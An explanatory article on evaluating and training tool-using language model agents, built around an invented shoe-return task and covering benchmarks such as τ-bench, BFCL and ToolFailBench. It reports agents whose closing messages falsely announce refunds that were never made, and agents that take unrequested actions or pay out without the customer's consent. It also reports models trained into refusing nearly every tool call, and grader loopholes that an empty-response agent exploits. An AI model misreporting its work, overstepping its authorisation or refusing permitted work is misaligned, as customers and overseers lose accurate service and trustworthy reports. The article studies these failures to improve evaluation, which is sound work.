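# Evaluation and optimisation targets for tool-using language model agents

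## How a tool-using agent works and what can be scored

A tool-using agent is a language model that works on a task by calling software functions, known as tools, reading what they return and choosing what to do next. A tool might search the web, run a command, look up a customer's order or pay out money. Testers of ordinary chatbots mostly grade text. An agent also changes things, usually over many steps, so its testers must choose whether to score the final message, the records it left behind or the steps along the way. The choice matters because developers then tune and train their agents to raise the chosen score.

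The running example is an invented return request. A customer writes to an online shop, "I'd like to return the shoes from my last order." The order contains a $90 pair of running shoes and a $140 pair of boots. The shop's agent has four tools: `find_orders`, `read_return_rules`, `issue_refund` and `message_customer`, which sends a message and returns the customer's reply.

### The agent loop

The model only produces text, so it cannot access the shop's database directly. A program around it, the scaffold, does everything else. The scaffold first gives the model the customer's request, the shop's domain rules and a description of each tool. Domain rules are written instructions on what the agent may and may not do. This shop's two rules require the agent to read the return rules before any refund and to get an explicit yes from the customer before paying out.

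The model then writes either a message or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. A sensible first call here is `find_orders` with the customer's account number. The scaffold runs the function, adds the result to the conversation and sends it all back to the model, which writes its next message or call. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers building on its Claude models, describes this as a while loop in which the scaffold keeps running tools as long as the model's replies end with a tool request. Any other ending stops the loop, including a finished answer, a refusal or a reply cut off at its length limit, so the loop can end without a refund being issued.

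A good run of the shoe return takes five calls. The agent finds the order, which lists two pairs. It reads the return rules, which allow returns within 30 days of delivery, and both pairs qualify. It asks the customer which pair to return and whether a refund to the original card is all right. The customer answers "the boots, yes please". The agent refunds $140 and sends a confirmation. Then the model writes a closing message with no tool call, and the loop ends.

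The full record of that attempt (messages, calls, results, final answer) is its trajectory. The environment state is the condition of the shop's systems at a given moment, including which orders exist, which items count as returned, and how much each customer has been refunded. The agent sees only the parts of the state that its tools return. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into reads, writes and communications, of which only writes change the database. The shoe return needs a single write, the refund. If the agent had also refunded the running shoes, that would have been a side effect, a change to the environment that the task did not require.

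### What the model receives about a tool

The model never gets the code behind a tool. It gets the tool schema: a name, a description in plain language and a formal list of the arguments with their types. For the refund tool the schema might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refund one delivered item to the original card. Cannot be undone.",
  "inputSchema": {
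    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "string" },
      "item_id": { "type": "string" },
      "amount": { "type": "number" }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "item_id", "amount"]
  }
}
```

Software can catch some mistakes from the schema alone, such as a call with no `item_id`. But a call that refunds the running shoes fits the schema just as well as one that refunds the boots.

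The layout follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for offering tools to a model. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026), and it has spread widely. Its main software kits were downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to a July release note (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server holds the tools. The scaffold fetches the list of tools from the server, passes it to the model and forwards each call the model writes.

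The Model Context Protocol's specification page, *Tools* (2026), distinguishes two kinds of error. Calling a tool that does not exist produces a protocol error, which models are less likely to be able to fix. Requesting a refund for an item outside the return window produces a tool execution error, with an explanation that the scaffold should pass to the model so that it can correct itself. A tester can also score what an agent does after such an error.

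The wording of a schema matters too. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (Bousetouane, 2026) held the model fixed, varied the instructions and tool descriptions around it, and found that better schemas went with better tool use. The author is affiliated with ProofAgent.ai, whose own software produced the scores, so the result calls for some caution. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats any score for "an agent" as a score for the model and its scaffold working together. The same model with a vaguer description of `issue_refund` therefore counts as a different agent for testing purposes.

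### Five decisions

The shoe return contains five decisions, and an agent can get any one of them wrong while getting the others right.

1. Which tool to call. The agent needs `find_orders` before it can do anything useful. An agent that skips the lookup and makes up an order number has failed here.
2. In what order to work. Reading the return rules after issuing the refund uses the same tools as reading them before. It also breaks a domain rule, and if the item turns out not to qualify, the money has already gone.
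3. When to stop. Some agents stop early, for instance after telling the customer that a refund is on its way and before issuing one. Others carry on past the end and refund the boots twice.
4. Whether to ask which pair. The question costs the customer a few seconds, and a wrong guess costs a wrong refund. Had the order held only one pair, the same question would just be a nuisance.
5. How to format the call. The schema wants the number 140 and an item identifier. "$140.00" and "the brown boots" would mean the same thing to a person and will probably produce an error.

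Suppose the agent refunds the running shoes without asking. It picks the right tool, works in the right order, stops at the right moment and formats the call correctly. The developer can't tell from a result of "failed" alone that the agent's only mistake was not asking.

### From single calls to whole tasks

The loop took roughly its present form in 2022, when *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) prompted a model to alternate written reasoning with actions such as searching Wikipedia or finishing with an answer. With one or two worked examples in the prompt, it beat systems trained by imitation or reinforcement learning by 34 percentage points on a simulated household game and 10 on a simulated shopping site. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) then trained a fairly small model to insert calls to a calculator, a search engine and three other tools into its own text.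 Testing at first concentrated on whether the model named the right function with the right arguments in a single call. On the best-known test of this kind, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) reported that leading models already excelled at single-turn calls, while memory and long tasks remained open problems. Tests of whole tasks developed over the same period. One of them, τ-bench (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), compares the database at the end of a customer-service conversation with the one that should have resulted. Whole tasks are still hard. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduced ThinkingBox-Bench, a set of 507 business tasks on which the strongest model tested, Claude Opus 5, passed 66.5% of its attempts.

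All of these are benchmarks: fixed collections of tasks, with fixed rules for scoring, that different agents can attempt under the same conditions. Li and colleagues write each of their tasks as five parts,

$$x = (b_0, g, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{U}, \mathcal{C}),$$

and the shoe return fits the notation easily. The starting state $b_0$ is a database in which the order holds two delivered pairs and no refunds. The goal $g$ is to get the money back for the boots. $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of four tools. $\mathcal{U}$ is the simulated user, a second language model that plays the customer. It opens with the vague request, and it mentions the boots only if the agent asks. Without that restriction the task would not test asking at all.

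$\mathcal{C}$ is a list of checks $c_1, \dots, c_m$, which the agent cannot see. Each check comes out as 1 or 0, and the verdict on an attempt is their product:

$$V = c_1 \times c_2 \times \dots \times c_m.$$

Two checks are enough to score the shoe example. Let $c_1$ be 1 if the database holds a $140 refund for the boots, and $c_2$ be 1 if nothing else in it has changed. The score is the product of the two, so the good run scores 1 × 1 = 1. An agent that refunds both pairs to be safe scores 1 × 0 = 0, and any other agent that changes something else in the database also scores 0.

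The scaffold has to reset the database to $b_0$ before each attempt. Otherwise the second attempt would start with the boots already refunded.

### Outcome checks and process measures

*Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, a 2025 survey, separates what to evaluate from how to evaluate it. The five decisions belong to the "what". The main divide in the "how" is between outcomes and process. An outcome check, like the verdict $V$ above, tests what an attempt left behind, such as database records, files or the final answer. A process measure scores how the agent proceeded, for example whether it read the return rules before paying, whether the customer said yes, or how many calls it made.

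Scoring an agent by its closing message is unreliable because the message can claim success when the task has failed. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined failed attempts at simulated customer-service tasks and found that the agent's last message claimed success in 45% of the airline cases and 47% of the retail ones. A typical message announced a refund that was not in the database. In telecom tasks, where the simulated user could also act on the system and check it, the share was 3%. Advani classified the messages by matching phrases, and human readers agreed with the labels on 91.5% of a 200-case sample. An outcome check catches all of these failures because it tests whether the required change, such as a refund, was actually made.

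A valid tool call does not prove that the agent completed the task. Li and colleagues assigned each failed attempt a dominant cause. In about 10% of failures, averaged across models, the agent successfully ran a tool that changed the database but left the database in the wrong state.

Outcome checks also miss some faults in how an agent reached its result. Cao and colleagues checked attempts that τ-bench had marked as successes for broken rules, invented facts and ignored requests. Depending on the model, between 27% and 78% of the successes contained at least one of these. *Willful Disobedience*, a 2026 study of agent trajectories, found procedural violations in 48 of 58 attempts with a perfect score. Neither set of figures supports broad conclusions. Cao and colleagues used a language model as the judge, and when they read 131 cases by hand they also found faults in the benchmark. The 58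 attempts all came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now an old model. But the problem does not depend on the model, because a check that compares databases cannot detect whether the customer said yes.

In the shoe example, an agent that picks a pair at random without ever asking will pass the outcome check about half the time. When it passes, it leaves the same refund record as the good run, so the two runs can be distinguished only by their trajectories.

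The main problem with scoring an agent's steps is that there is usually more than one good way to do a task. An agent could read the return rules before or after looking up the order, for example, with the same result for the customer. *Beyond the Final Answer*, a 2025 paper on scoring trajectories, warns that comparison with a single reference path can misjudge an agent, while writing down every acceptable path takes too much work. Anthropic's engineers came to a similar view from practice. They found that tests requiring particular calls in a particular order were too brittle, because agents kept finding valid routes the designers had not anticipated. They generally prefer to grade what the agent produced.

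A process measure does not have to prescribe a path, though. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, scores progress on subgoals, which distinguishes an agent that gets halfway through a task from one that never started. For every step, a language model judges which subgoal the step serves, whether that subgoal is feasible at that point, and whether the agent advanced or completed it.

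A sensible evaluation of the shoe return would combine an outcome check on the refund with a process check that the customer said yes, because the shop's rules require the customer's yes even if the refund is correct. The evaluation can ignore the order of the two lookups.

### Targets for measuring and targets for training

A developer can use a score to evaluate an agent or as a reward, which is the number that training pushes the model to increase. Li and colleagues used their verdict $V$ both ways. After training with $V$ as the reward, Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, passed 60.8% of attempts on their benchmark, up from 51.7%.

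The training target and the measure can also be quite different things. Schick and colleagues had no task verdict to train on. They took ordinary text, had the model propose tool calls at various points in it, ran the calls, and asked whether each result helped the model predict the words that followed. Write $L^{+}$ for the prediction error when the model has the call and its result, and $L^{-}$ for the error without the result (the lower of two values, one with no call at all and one with the call but no answer). They kept a call for training only if

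$$L^{-} - L^{+} \geq \tau_f,$$

where $\tau_f$ is a threshold that they set for each tool. Nothing in this formula mentions a user or a task. To find out whether the training had worked they needed separate tests, and on three sets of fill-in-the-fact questions the trained model beat the best comparable model without tools by 5 to 19 percentage points.

A gap in a measure does more damage when the measure is used as a reward, because training then reinforces behaviour that the measure fails to penalise. Anthropic's engineers give the example of web search. If the tests cover only questions where the agent should search, the developer may end up with an agent that searches for almost everything. They therefore added questions that the model should answer without searching. The shoe-return example has the same weakness. If every order in the training set contains two pairs, asking "which pair?"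 is always rewarded, and nothing in training teaches the model to skip the question when a customer bought only one pair.

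## Defining success and writing the check for it

A tester should write the check before any agent attempts the task, because reading the transcripts first makes it tempting to count whatever the agent did as a success. For each task, the tester specifies five things, shown here for the shoe return.

1. The starting state. The order holds the running shoes and the boots, both delivered twelve days ago and neither refunded. The tester also fixes today's date, because the 30-day return window depends on it, and plants a few records that the agent should leave alone, such as an older order and an address with an odd-looking postcode.
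2. The request. The customer asks to return "the shoes from my last order", without saying which pair.
3. The facts that the simulated user reveals only if the agent asks. The customer means the boots and is happy with a refund to the original card.
4. The required changes. The database must gain one refund of $140 for the boots, to that card.
5. The forbidden changes. The simplest rule forbids every change that the task does not require, apart from harmless ones such as timestamps.

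The checks follow almost mechanically. Keep the earlier $c_1$ (the refund exists) and $c_2$ (nothing else has changed), and let $c_3$ be 1 if the customer agreed before the agent paid. The verdict is then $V = c_1 \times c_2 \times c_3$. Suppose the shop has also given the agent a tool for editing customer details. Four attempts then come out like this:

| Attempt | $c_1$ | $c_2$ | $c_3$ | $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
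| Asks, then refunds the boots | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Guesses the boots without asking | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks, refunds the boots, also "corrects" the postcode | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sends an empty reply and stops | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The customer never asked for the postcode edit, helpful as it looks, and the agent had not checked that the old postcode was wrong. *τ-knowledge*, a 2026 report from Sierra, which maintains τ-bench, describes real agents that carry out every expected action and then take extra ones without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute alongside a card replacement.

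An average of the three checks would give the postcode editor two thirds and the empty reply one third, which is a lot for doing nothing. There is a middle way. Long, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LiveClawBench*, a benchmark for personal assistants, score their safety tasks by subtraction:

$$R^{\text{safe}} = \max\Big(0,\; R^{\text{cap}} - \sum_k d_k\Big),$$

where $R^{\text{cap}}$ is the ordinary score for completing the task, between 0 and 1, and each $d_k$ is a deduction for one violation. With a deduction of 0.3, the postcode edit would leave the agent on 0.7. That separates a flawed success from a plain failure, but somebody has to decide what a wrong postcode is worth. A tester who uses the product can keep most of the same information by recording every $c_i$ next to the verdict.

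The checks need testing too. A hand-written correct solution should score 1, an agent that does nothing should score 0, and each check should have one bad attempt that fails it. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested their programmed checks this way, on both good and bad cases, in *EverydayBench*, a benchmark of everyday web tasks.

### Four ways to grade an attempt

The three checks above use different methods. Check $c_1$ is an executable assertion, a small program that tests a single property. Check $c_2$ compares the final state with the expected one. For $c_3$, a program can confirm that the customer replied between the agent's question and the refund, but deciding whether "go on then" counts as a yes probably requires a language model applying a rubric, a written description of what should pass. Some testers also compare the agent's calls with a reference trajectory, a recorded correct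 run.

All four methods make mistakes in both directions:

| Method | Wrongly accepts | Wrongly rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the final state | A refund of the boots that the customer never approved | A refund with a differently worded note, if the comparison covers notes |
| Matching a reference trajectory | The right calls followed by a message giving the wrong amount, if only calls count | A run that reads the return rules before finding the order |
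| Executable assertions | A second refund, if nobody wrote an assertion against it | "A hundred and forty dollars", if the assertion searches for "140" |
| A language model with a rubric | A convincing announcement of a refund that never happened, if the judge reads only the conversation | A sound attempt that the judge misreads |

State comparison works best when a task has exactly one correct final state. If a shop would accept either a refund or store credit, the tester needs an answer key for each, or a simulated user who firmly prefers one. *Agent-Diff* (2026) uses a version of state comparison, grading 224 tasks on business software by the changes the agent made.

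Assertions can break when something outside the test changes. OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, had assertions that depended on finding particular elements in the code of live web pages. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that changes to the websites had broken 13 of its 46 browser tasks. The benchmark understated a leading open agent's score on the browser tasks by 28 percentage points.

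A language model judge is the most flexible grader, but it scores generously when given only a rubric. Huang and colleagues had three versions of a judge score the same 50 recorded attempts. With only the rubric, the judge gave an average of 67 out of 100. When it also received the results of programmed tests and of comparisons between the agent's claims and the web pages it cited, the average fell to 50. Its repeated scorings also varied less, with a typical spread of 1.4 points compared with 2.6. It is therefore better to establish the facts by program where possible and have the judge weigh them.

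### Outcomes alone, or the process as well

The argument for grading only outcomes is that an agent can reach a correct refund in many ways, so a check on its steps can fail a valid attempt.

An agent can also reach the right answer by a wrong route. Yao and colleagues acknowledged this when they introduced τ-bench, and one of their experiments suggests that the problem is not minor. They removed the domain rules from the agent's prompt and reran the tasks. On airline tasks, where the rules are harder to guess, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. On retail tasks it fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, so the retail score was apparently measuring common sense more than rule-following.

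A tester can close part of this gap without a process measure by writing two versions of the task and requiring the agent to pass both. In one version the customer wants to return the boots, and in the other the running shoes. An agent that always picks the boots fails one version, and an agent that picks at random passes both a quarter of the time. This method doesn't check for consent, because an agent that asks "which pair?" and then issues the refund without the required confirmation still leaves correct records in both versions.

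Process checks probably belong at the write steps. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, analysed recorded attempts at τ-bench tasks and found that each additional deviation in a write step cut the odds of success by up to 92% on airline tasks and up to 96% on retail tasks. A 92% cut would take an agent with even odds down to a success rate of about 7%. For the shoe return, this means checking that the agent has read the return rules and that the customer has said yes before `issue_refund` runs. These checks constrain the agent only at the refund, which it cannot undo, and leave it free to choose the rest of its route.

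### What went wrong with τ-bench, and the repairs

τ-bench is the most instructive case of outcome grading, because its design was careful and it still went wrong in several ways. The 2024 version had 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. The simulated user worked from an instruction that the agent could not see. In one task the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only one of those is possible, she prefers whatever saves the most money, and she wants to know the savings either way. All that detail is there to force a single right ending.

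The score for an attempt was a product of two checks,

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}.$$

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the key. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain certain strings, which in this task are the amounts "54.04" and "41.64". Yao and colleagues looked for ambiguous instructions by running GPT-4 Turbo more than 40 times on every retail task and inspecting the tasks it rarely or never passed. GPT-4o, the best model at the time, passed 61.2% of retail attempts and 35.2% of airline ones.

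Some of the tasks were deliberately impossible. A customer might ask for a ticket change that the airline's rules forbid, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. An agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged. Such tasks made up 38% of the airline set and 6% of the retail set. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent returning empty responses passed them all, scoring 38% on the airline set, ahead of GPT-4o. They also found a smaller flaw in the string check, which let an agent pass 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks by printing the entire database.

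The check for the shoe return would have the same flaw if the boots had arrived 45 days ago. The correct outcome would then be no refund, but the check would also have to confirm that the agent found the order and told the customer that the return window had closed.

The answer keys also had faults. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a leaderboard page, lists 24 of the 50 airline tasks as having known problems. Its companion, Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, keeps the other 26 and describes what was wrong with the rest. Some keys had incorrect passenger details. Others required the agent to cancel flights that the airline's rules did not allow it to cancel, so an agent could pass only by breaking the rules. Some tasks were impossible because they involved dates already in the past. The highest score is 58.8% on all 50 tasks and 83.1% on the clean 26. If both pages draw on the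 same runs, the agent that leads on the clean tasks failed at least about two-thirds of the faulty ones, and readers of the original leaderboard would have blamed the agent for those failures.

The repairs came with new kinds of task. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the simulated user also has tools, so the agent has to talk the user through some of the steps. A program assembles these tasks from small parts that it can verify one by one. According to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), an attempt at an airline or retail task passes only if the database is correct and the agent has told the user everything essential.

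Sierra released τ³-bench on 18 March 2026. According to the project's documentation, more than 75 task fixes removed incorrect expected actions, clarified ambiguous instructions and corrected impossible constraints. Many of these fixes came from an audit by Amazon and some from Anthropic, according to the release announcement. τ-bench scores from before and after the fixes are not comparable, so a reported score should always include the benchmark version.

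The benchmark's older domains leave less and less room to measure improvement. Sierra reports that leading models routinely pass more than 80% of airline, retail and telecom tasks on the first try. Sierra's *τ-voice* reports 67% for the best voice agent in April 2026, compared with about 85% for the best text models. A new banking domain is much harder. Its rules are scattered over 698 documents, and the average task requires 18.6 of them and 9.5 tool calls. GPT-5.2 passed 25.5% of these tasks at launch, and the best result was around 40% even when the agent was given the right documents. GPT-5.5 has since reached 37.4% without being given the documents. That figure predates the GPT-6 models, so it may well be out of date.

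The newest benchmark in the family, τ^τ-bench (September 2026), requires a coding agent to build the customer-service agent itself. The coding agent receives a business's records, some existing code and a client to question. The benchmark scores the resulting agent on conversations with simulated customers. Agents built by Claude Opus 5 passed 23.9% of these conversations, compared with 82.2% for a reference agent written by experts.

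### Answers that change, and requests with many answers

Every τ-bench answer comes from a database that nobody else changes, but many useful requests depend on data that other people keep changing. One task in LiveMCP-101, a benchmark of 101 requests that agents answer with live tools, is to list the five most recently opened unresolved issues in a busy software project. An answer key for that task could be wrong a day after it was written.

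*LiveMCP-101* (Yin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) therefore stores a plan for each task instead of an answer. A language model drafted the plans, and people spent about 120 hours correcting them. At test time, two agents run in parallel. A reference agent follows the plan step by step, using the live tools, and produces the answer that is correct at that moment. The agent under test gets only the request and between 76 and 125 tools, many of them irrelevant. A language model then scores its result against the reference on a five-point scale, and only the top mark counts as success. GPT-5 did best of the 18 models tested, succeeding on 58.4% of all tasks and 39.0% of the hardest ones.

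This approach handles answers that become outdated, but it still assumes there is one right answer. It also relies on GPT-4.1 both to follow the plan and to judge the result, and an error in either role can fail an agent that did nothing wrong.

Many requests have no single correct answer. One EverydayBench task asks the agent to recommend one to three studio flats, and different agents can validly choose different flats. Huang and colleagues therefore grade each submission against fixed criteria, an average of 7.6 per task, instead of a fixed answer. Programs check the criteria that can be decided from the submission alone, such as whether the monthly cost adds up and stays under the limit. A language model compares factual claims, such as the rent, with the web page the agent cited. For the rest, including whether the recommendation is useful to the person who asked, a judge scores each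 part of the work from 1 to 5 against written descriptions.

A task passes if the weighted score reaches 85% and no part scores below 3. This is looser than a product of checks, where any failed check fails the attempt. A failed test or an unsupported claim instead goes to the judge as evidence, because one cited page that fails to load may matter little. Like a product, though, the minimum of 3 prevents an agent from making up for a missing piece by doing well elsewhere.

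Huang and colleagues measured how well the judge agreed with human annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On whether a page supported a claim, agreement was 0.71 between the judge and the annotators and 0.81 among the annotators themselves. On the 1-to-5 quality scores, the figures were 0.63 and 0.64. The judge is therefore about as good as another person at rating quality, and somewhat worse at checking sources.

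When the team judged the same finished work again, the average score fell from 69.0% to 63.0% after 20 days and 61.4% after 30, because prices and availability on the cited live pages had changed. Fresh runs a month apart showed no such decline, and the three agents ranked in the same order. Anyone comparing agents on live tasks should therefore run and judge them all at about the same time. Of 23 combinations of model and scaffold, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, both in Anthropic's Claude Code, tied for the best result, each passing 54.55% of the tasks.

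### Which tasks to write

Even a good check is of little use if the tasks don't reflect real requests. Long and colleagues argue that benchmark builders tend to choose tasks that are easy to simulate and verify, and so leave out much of what makes real requests hard. For LiveClawBench, they built 134 tasks across 10 domains and 22 imitation services, of the kind that might hold a user's email or calendar. They labelled each task according to which of six sources of difficulty it contained. A task might span several services, start from corrupted data, leave part of the goal unstated or require the agent to update stored knowledge. The environment might also change midway, or the agent might have to verify its result again after a change.

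They then estimated how much of the variation in a model's scores across tasks each kind of label explains. To do this, they fitted the scores to both sets of labels and divided the explained variation between them.

| Models, by overall score | Explained by domain | Explained by sources of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 9.6% | 18.6% |
| Middle 6 | 12.9% | 21.1% |
| Bottom 6 | 17.7% | 16.1% |

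For the stronger models, labels for what makes a task hard explain nearly twice as much of the variation in results as labels for its domain, such as email or shopping. The weakest models still struggle with some domains as such. Even for the top group, the two kinds of label together leave more than 70% of the variation unexplained, so neither predicts a single result well.

Some sources of difficulty also lowered scores more than others. Scores fell by an average of 17.4 points when the goal was unstated and by 11.6 when the task required working across services. They fell by 20.6 when the agent had to verify a result again after something had changed, though few tasks tested this.

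A tester with time to write ten more versions of the shoe return should therefore write ones where the order record lists the wrong delivery date, the refund tool fails halfway, or the customer switches from the boots to the running shoes just before the agent pays the refund. These are more informative than versions that replace the shoes with hats, coats or umbrellas.

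## Measuring tool choice and the use of results

When the shoe return goes wrong, the developer needs to know which step failed. An agent may wrongly tell the customer "you have 60 days" because it never read the return rules or because it read them and misquoted them, and each fault needs a different repair. The developer can tell such faults apart by asking four questions.

| Question | How the shop's agent could fail | What to count |
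|---|---|---|
| Was a call needed? | It quotes the return window without reading the rules, or looks up an order when the customer has only said thank you | Calls made when needed, and calls made when not |
| Was it the right tool? | It calls `find_orders` to learn the return window | Calls that name an accepted tool |
| Were the arguments right? | It calls `issue_refund` for the running shoes | Calls whose arguments match an accepted answer |
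| Did the answer rest on what came back? | The rules give 30 days and it tells the customer 60 | Answers that use the returned value |

Each question applies only to attempts that passed the previous one, so every percentage needs to be reported with its denominator. For example, an agent that skips nine necessary calls and makes the tenth correctly scores 100% on argument accuracy, because that score counts only the calls it made.

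### Checking the tool and its arguments

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) mostly tests the two middle questions. Suppose the customer has already chosen the boots and the model writes this call:

```
issue_refund(order_id="A17", item_id="boots-2", amount=140)
```

For single calls like this one, BFCL's checker doesn't run anything. It parses the text into an abstract syntax tree, a structured form with the function's name at the top and a branch for each argument. Then it compares the tree with an answer key, which for this call would look roughly like this:

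```json
{"issue_refund": {"order_id": ["A17"], "item_id": ["boots-2"], "amount": [140]}}
```

Each argument has a list of accepted values because several may be equally good, such as "NYC" and "New York" for a city. The call passes if it names the right function, includes every required argument and no invented ones, and gives each argument a value of the right type from its list. If a request needs several calls at once, their order doesn't matter.

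Patil and colleagues chose this method because it scales easily to thousands of functions without anyone having to build a working version of each one. But the checker evaluates only the call, so it can't verify whether the customer agreed to the refund.

BFCL also covers part of the first question by offering the model tools that don't fit the request. EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, a guide to running the benchmark, gives an example in which the user wants the area of a triangle with a base of 10 metres and a height of 5. The only available tool calculates body mass index from weight and height. The correct response contains no tool call, so a model passes whether it works out the 25 square metres itself or explains that it has no suitable tool. The benchmark has 1,124 such tasks out of 5,106.

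This scoring has a loophole, because a model that can't write a readable call is counted as making no call. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) reports this problem with Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model that usually wrote its calls as Python code inside an explanation. BFCL's official decoder found no call in any of its answers, so Phi-4-mini scored 0% wherever a call was needed and 100% on prompts with irrelevant tools. With a more lenient decoder, it scored 24.7% on BFCL's standard single-call prompts and 87.5% on prompts with irrelevant tools.

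Training can produce a similar imbalance. Kovalenko and Redchych trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on several mixtures of data and tested each version on BFCL:

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Correct calls | Correct refusals to call |
|---|---|---|
| Before their training | 88.0% | 88.8% |
| Public training data with its stock refusals left in | 31.4% | 95.8% |
| The same data with those refusals filtered out | 84.8% | 75.0% |
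| Filtered data plus "near misses" | 86.7% | 89.6% |

The second version has the best score for refusing, but it refuses nearly everything and so is close to useless. A near miss is an example in which the offered tool is on the right topic but can't do the job, and BFCL's irrelevant tools tend to be like this too. Adding near misses repaired the scores in both columns but did not make the model a safer shop assistant. On 547 separate shopping tasks, the near-miss version paid, cancelled or refunded without confirmation 64 times, compared with 24 for the filtered version and 7 for the original model.

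### What BFCL's fourth version added

BFCL began by testing single calls. According to Salesforce AI Research, the second version added functions and prompts contributed by users, and the third added multi-turn conversations. Gorilla, the Berkeley project behind the benchmark, announced the fourth version in July 2025. That version added tests of web search, with questions that take several linked searches, of memory, where the agent has to store facts and find them again later, and of sensitivity to prompt and output formats.

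These additions changed the meaning of the headline score. *ImproveAnyTask* (2026) sets out the weights, which amount to

$$J = 0.1\,(J_{\text{non-live}} + J_{\text{live}} + J_{\text{irrelevance}}) + 0.3\,J_{\text{multi-turn}} + 0.2\,(J_{\text{memory}} + J_{\text{web}}),$$

where "live" marks the user-contributed tasks and "non-live" the original ones. By EvalScope's task counts, memory and web search make up 13% of the tasks and 40% of the score. Single calls make up 49% of the tasks and 20% of the score. A model can write nearly flawless calls and still have a poor total.

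Recent tests that researchers ran themselves, outside the official leaderboard, show that pattern. In November 2026, *TOUMAII* (2026) reported that Granite 4.1 3B, a small IBM model, scored 87.0% on non-live calls, 76.5% on live calls, 33.6% on memory and 23.0% on multi-turn tasks, for a total of 37.8%. Kovalenko and Redchych's October figures for the untrained Qwen3-4B were similar, at 88.0% on non-live, 76.2% on live and 21.9% on multi-turn tasks. In August, *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) reported an average of 78.6% for 14 models on 309 single-turn tasks. The average was 95.4% on tasks that required picking one function from several, and 66.1% on live prompts that needed several calls at once.

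BFCL totals are comparable only if the runs included the same components, so Granite's total needs correcting before it is compared with others. The *TOUMAII* evaluation left out web search, which needs paid outside services, for that reason, and counting the missing component as zero caps the total at 80%. Removing web search and rescaling the other weights would raise Granite's total to about 47%.

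The multi-turn tasks also include a harder version of the irrelevance test, in which a function the agent needs is missing partway through a conversation. *PROOF-Gen* (2026) reports that Gemma 4 E4B passed none of these tasks and a version of Qwen3-4B passed 11.7%, compared with 17.2% and 30.0%, respectively, on ordinary multi-turn tasks. A pass requires the right calls at every turn, so the low scores partly reflect the general difficulty of multi-turn conversations.

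### Needless calls, skipped calls and ignored results

BFCL's single-call tests end when the model has written its call. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026), a benchmark presented in July 2026, tests what the model then does with the result. Its 1,000 tasks cover finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. The model needs a tool in 750 of them. The other 250 are controls, where the same tools are available but the model should answer directly.

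In the tool-required tasks, the tool returns an invented value that conflicts with the one the model probably remembers, such as a share price far from the familiar figure. If the invented value appears in the answer, the model must have used the result. The model first decides whether to call a tool, and the test program supplies the invented value. The model then writes its answer with the tools switched off.

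Soni sorts the failures into four types:

- Tool-Skip: the model needed a tool and made no valid call.
- Result-Ignore: it made the call and did not use what came back.
- Output-Fabrication: it added invented details that the result did not contain.
- Unnecessary-Tool-Use: it called a tool on a control task.

A rule-based program and two language model judges label each attempt, and the majority decides. Clean use is the share of tool-required tasks with none of the first three failures. Soni compared 19 models, five of which appear here:

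| Model | Clean use | Skipped tool | Ignored result | Fabricated | Needless calls on controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.33% | 11.80% | 1.74% | 0.13% | 0.81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.28% | 15.64% | 4.41% | 0.67% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.00% | 18.57% | 2.02% | 0.40% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.58% | 24.23% | 11.17% | 2.02% | 77.73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.32% | 20.64% | 30.43% | 1.61% | 98.39% |

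Grok-4.3 had the highest clean-use score, though its lead over the runner-up, another Grok model at 84.11%, is too small to distinguish from noise. Most of Grok-4.3's failures were skipped tool calls, and it nearly always used the results it received.

The largest contrast is between two models of about the same size. Qwen2.5-72B handled 98.00% of the control tasks correctly and Llama-3.1-70B handled 8.91%. Soni calls the Llama behaviour "Always-Call", but the table suggests that whether a task needed a tool made almost no difference. Llama-3.1-70B made a valid call on about 76% of the tasks that needed one and 78% of those that didn't. A test with only tool-required tasks would have missed this.

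Exact matching misses faithful paraphrases, so the rule-based program alone gives an average clean-use score of 71.05%, compared with 75.02% for the majority vote. The planted values are also false, so a model that distrusts an absurd share price counts as having ignored the result. This may partly explain why ignored results were most common in finance, with a median of 12.24% by the rule-based program, compared with 0.68% in cybersecurity. The models tested are also a generation or more behind the current ones.

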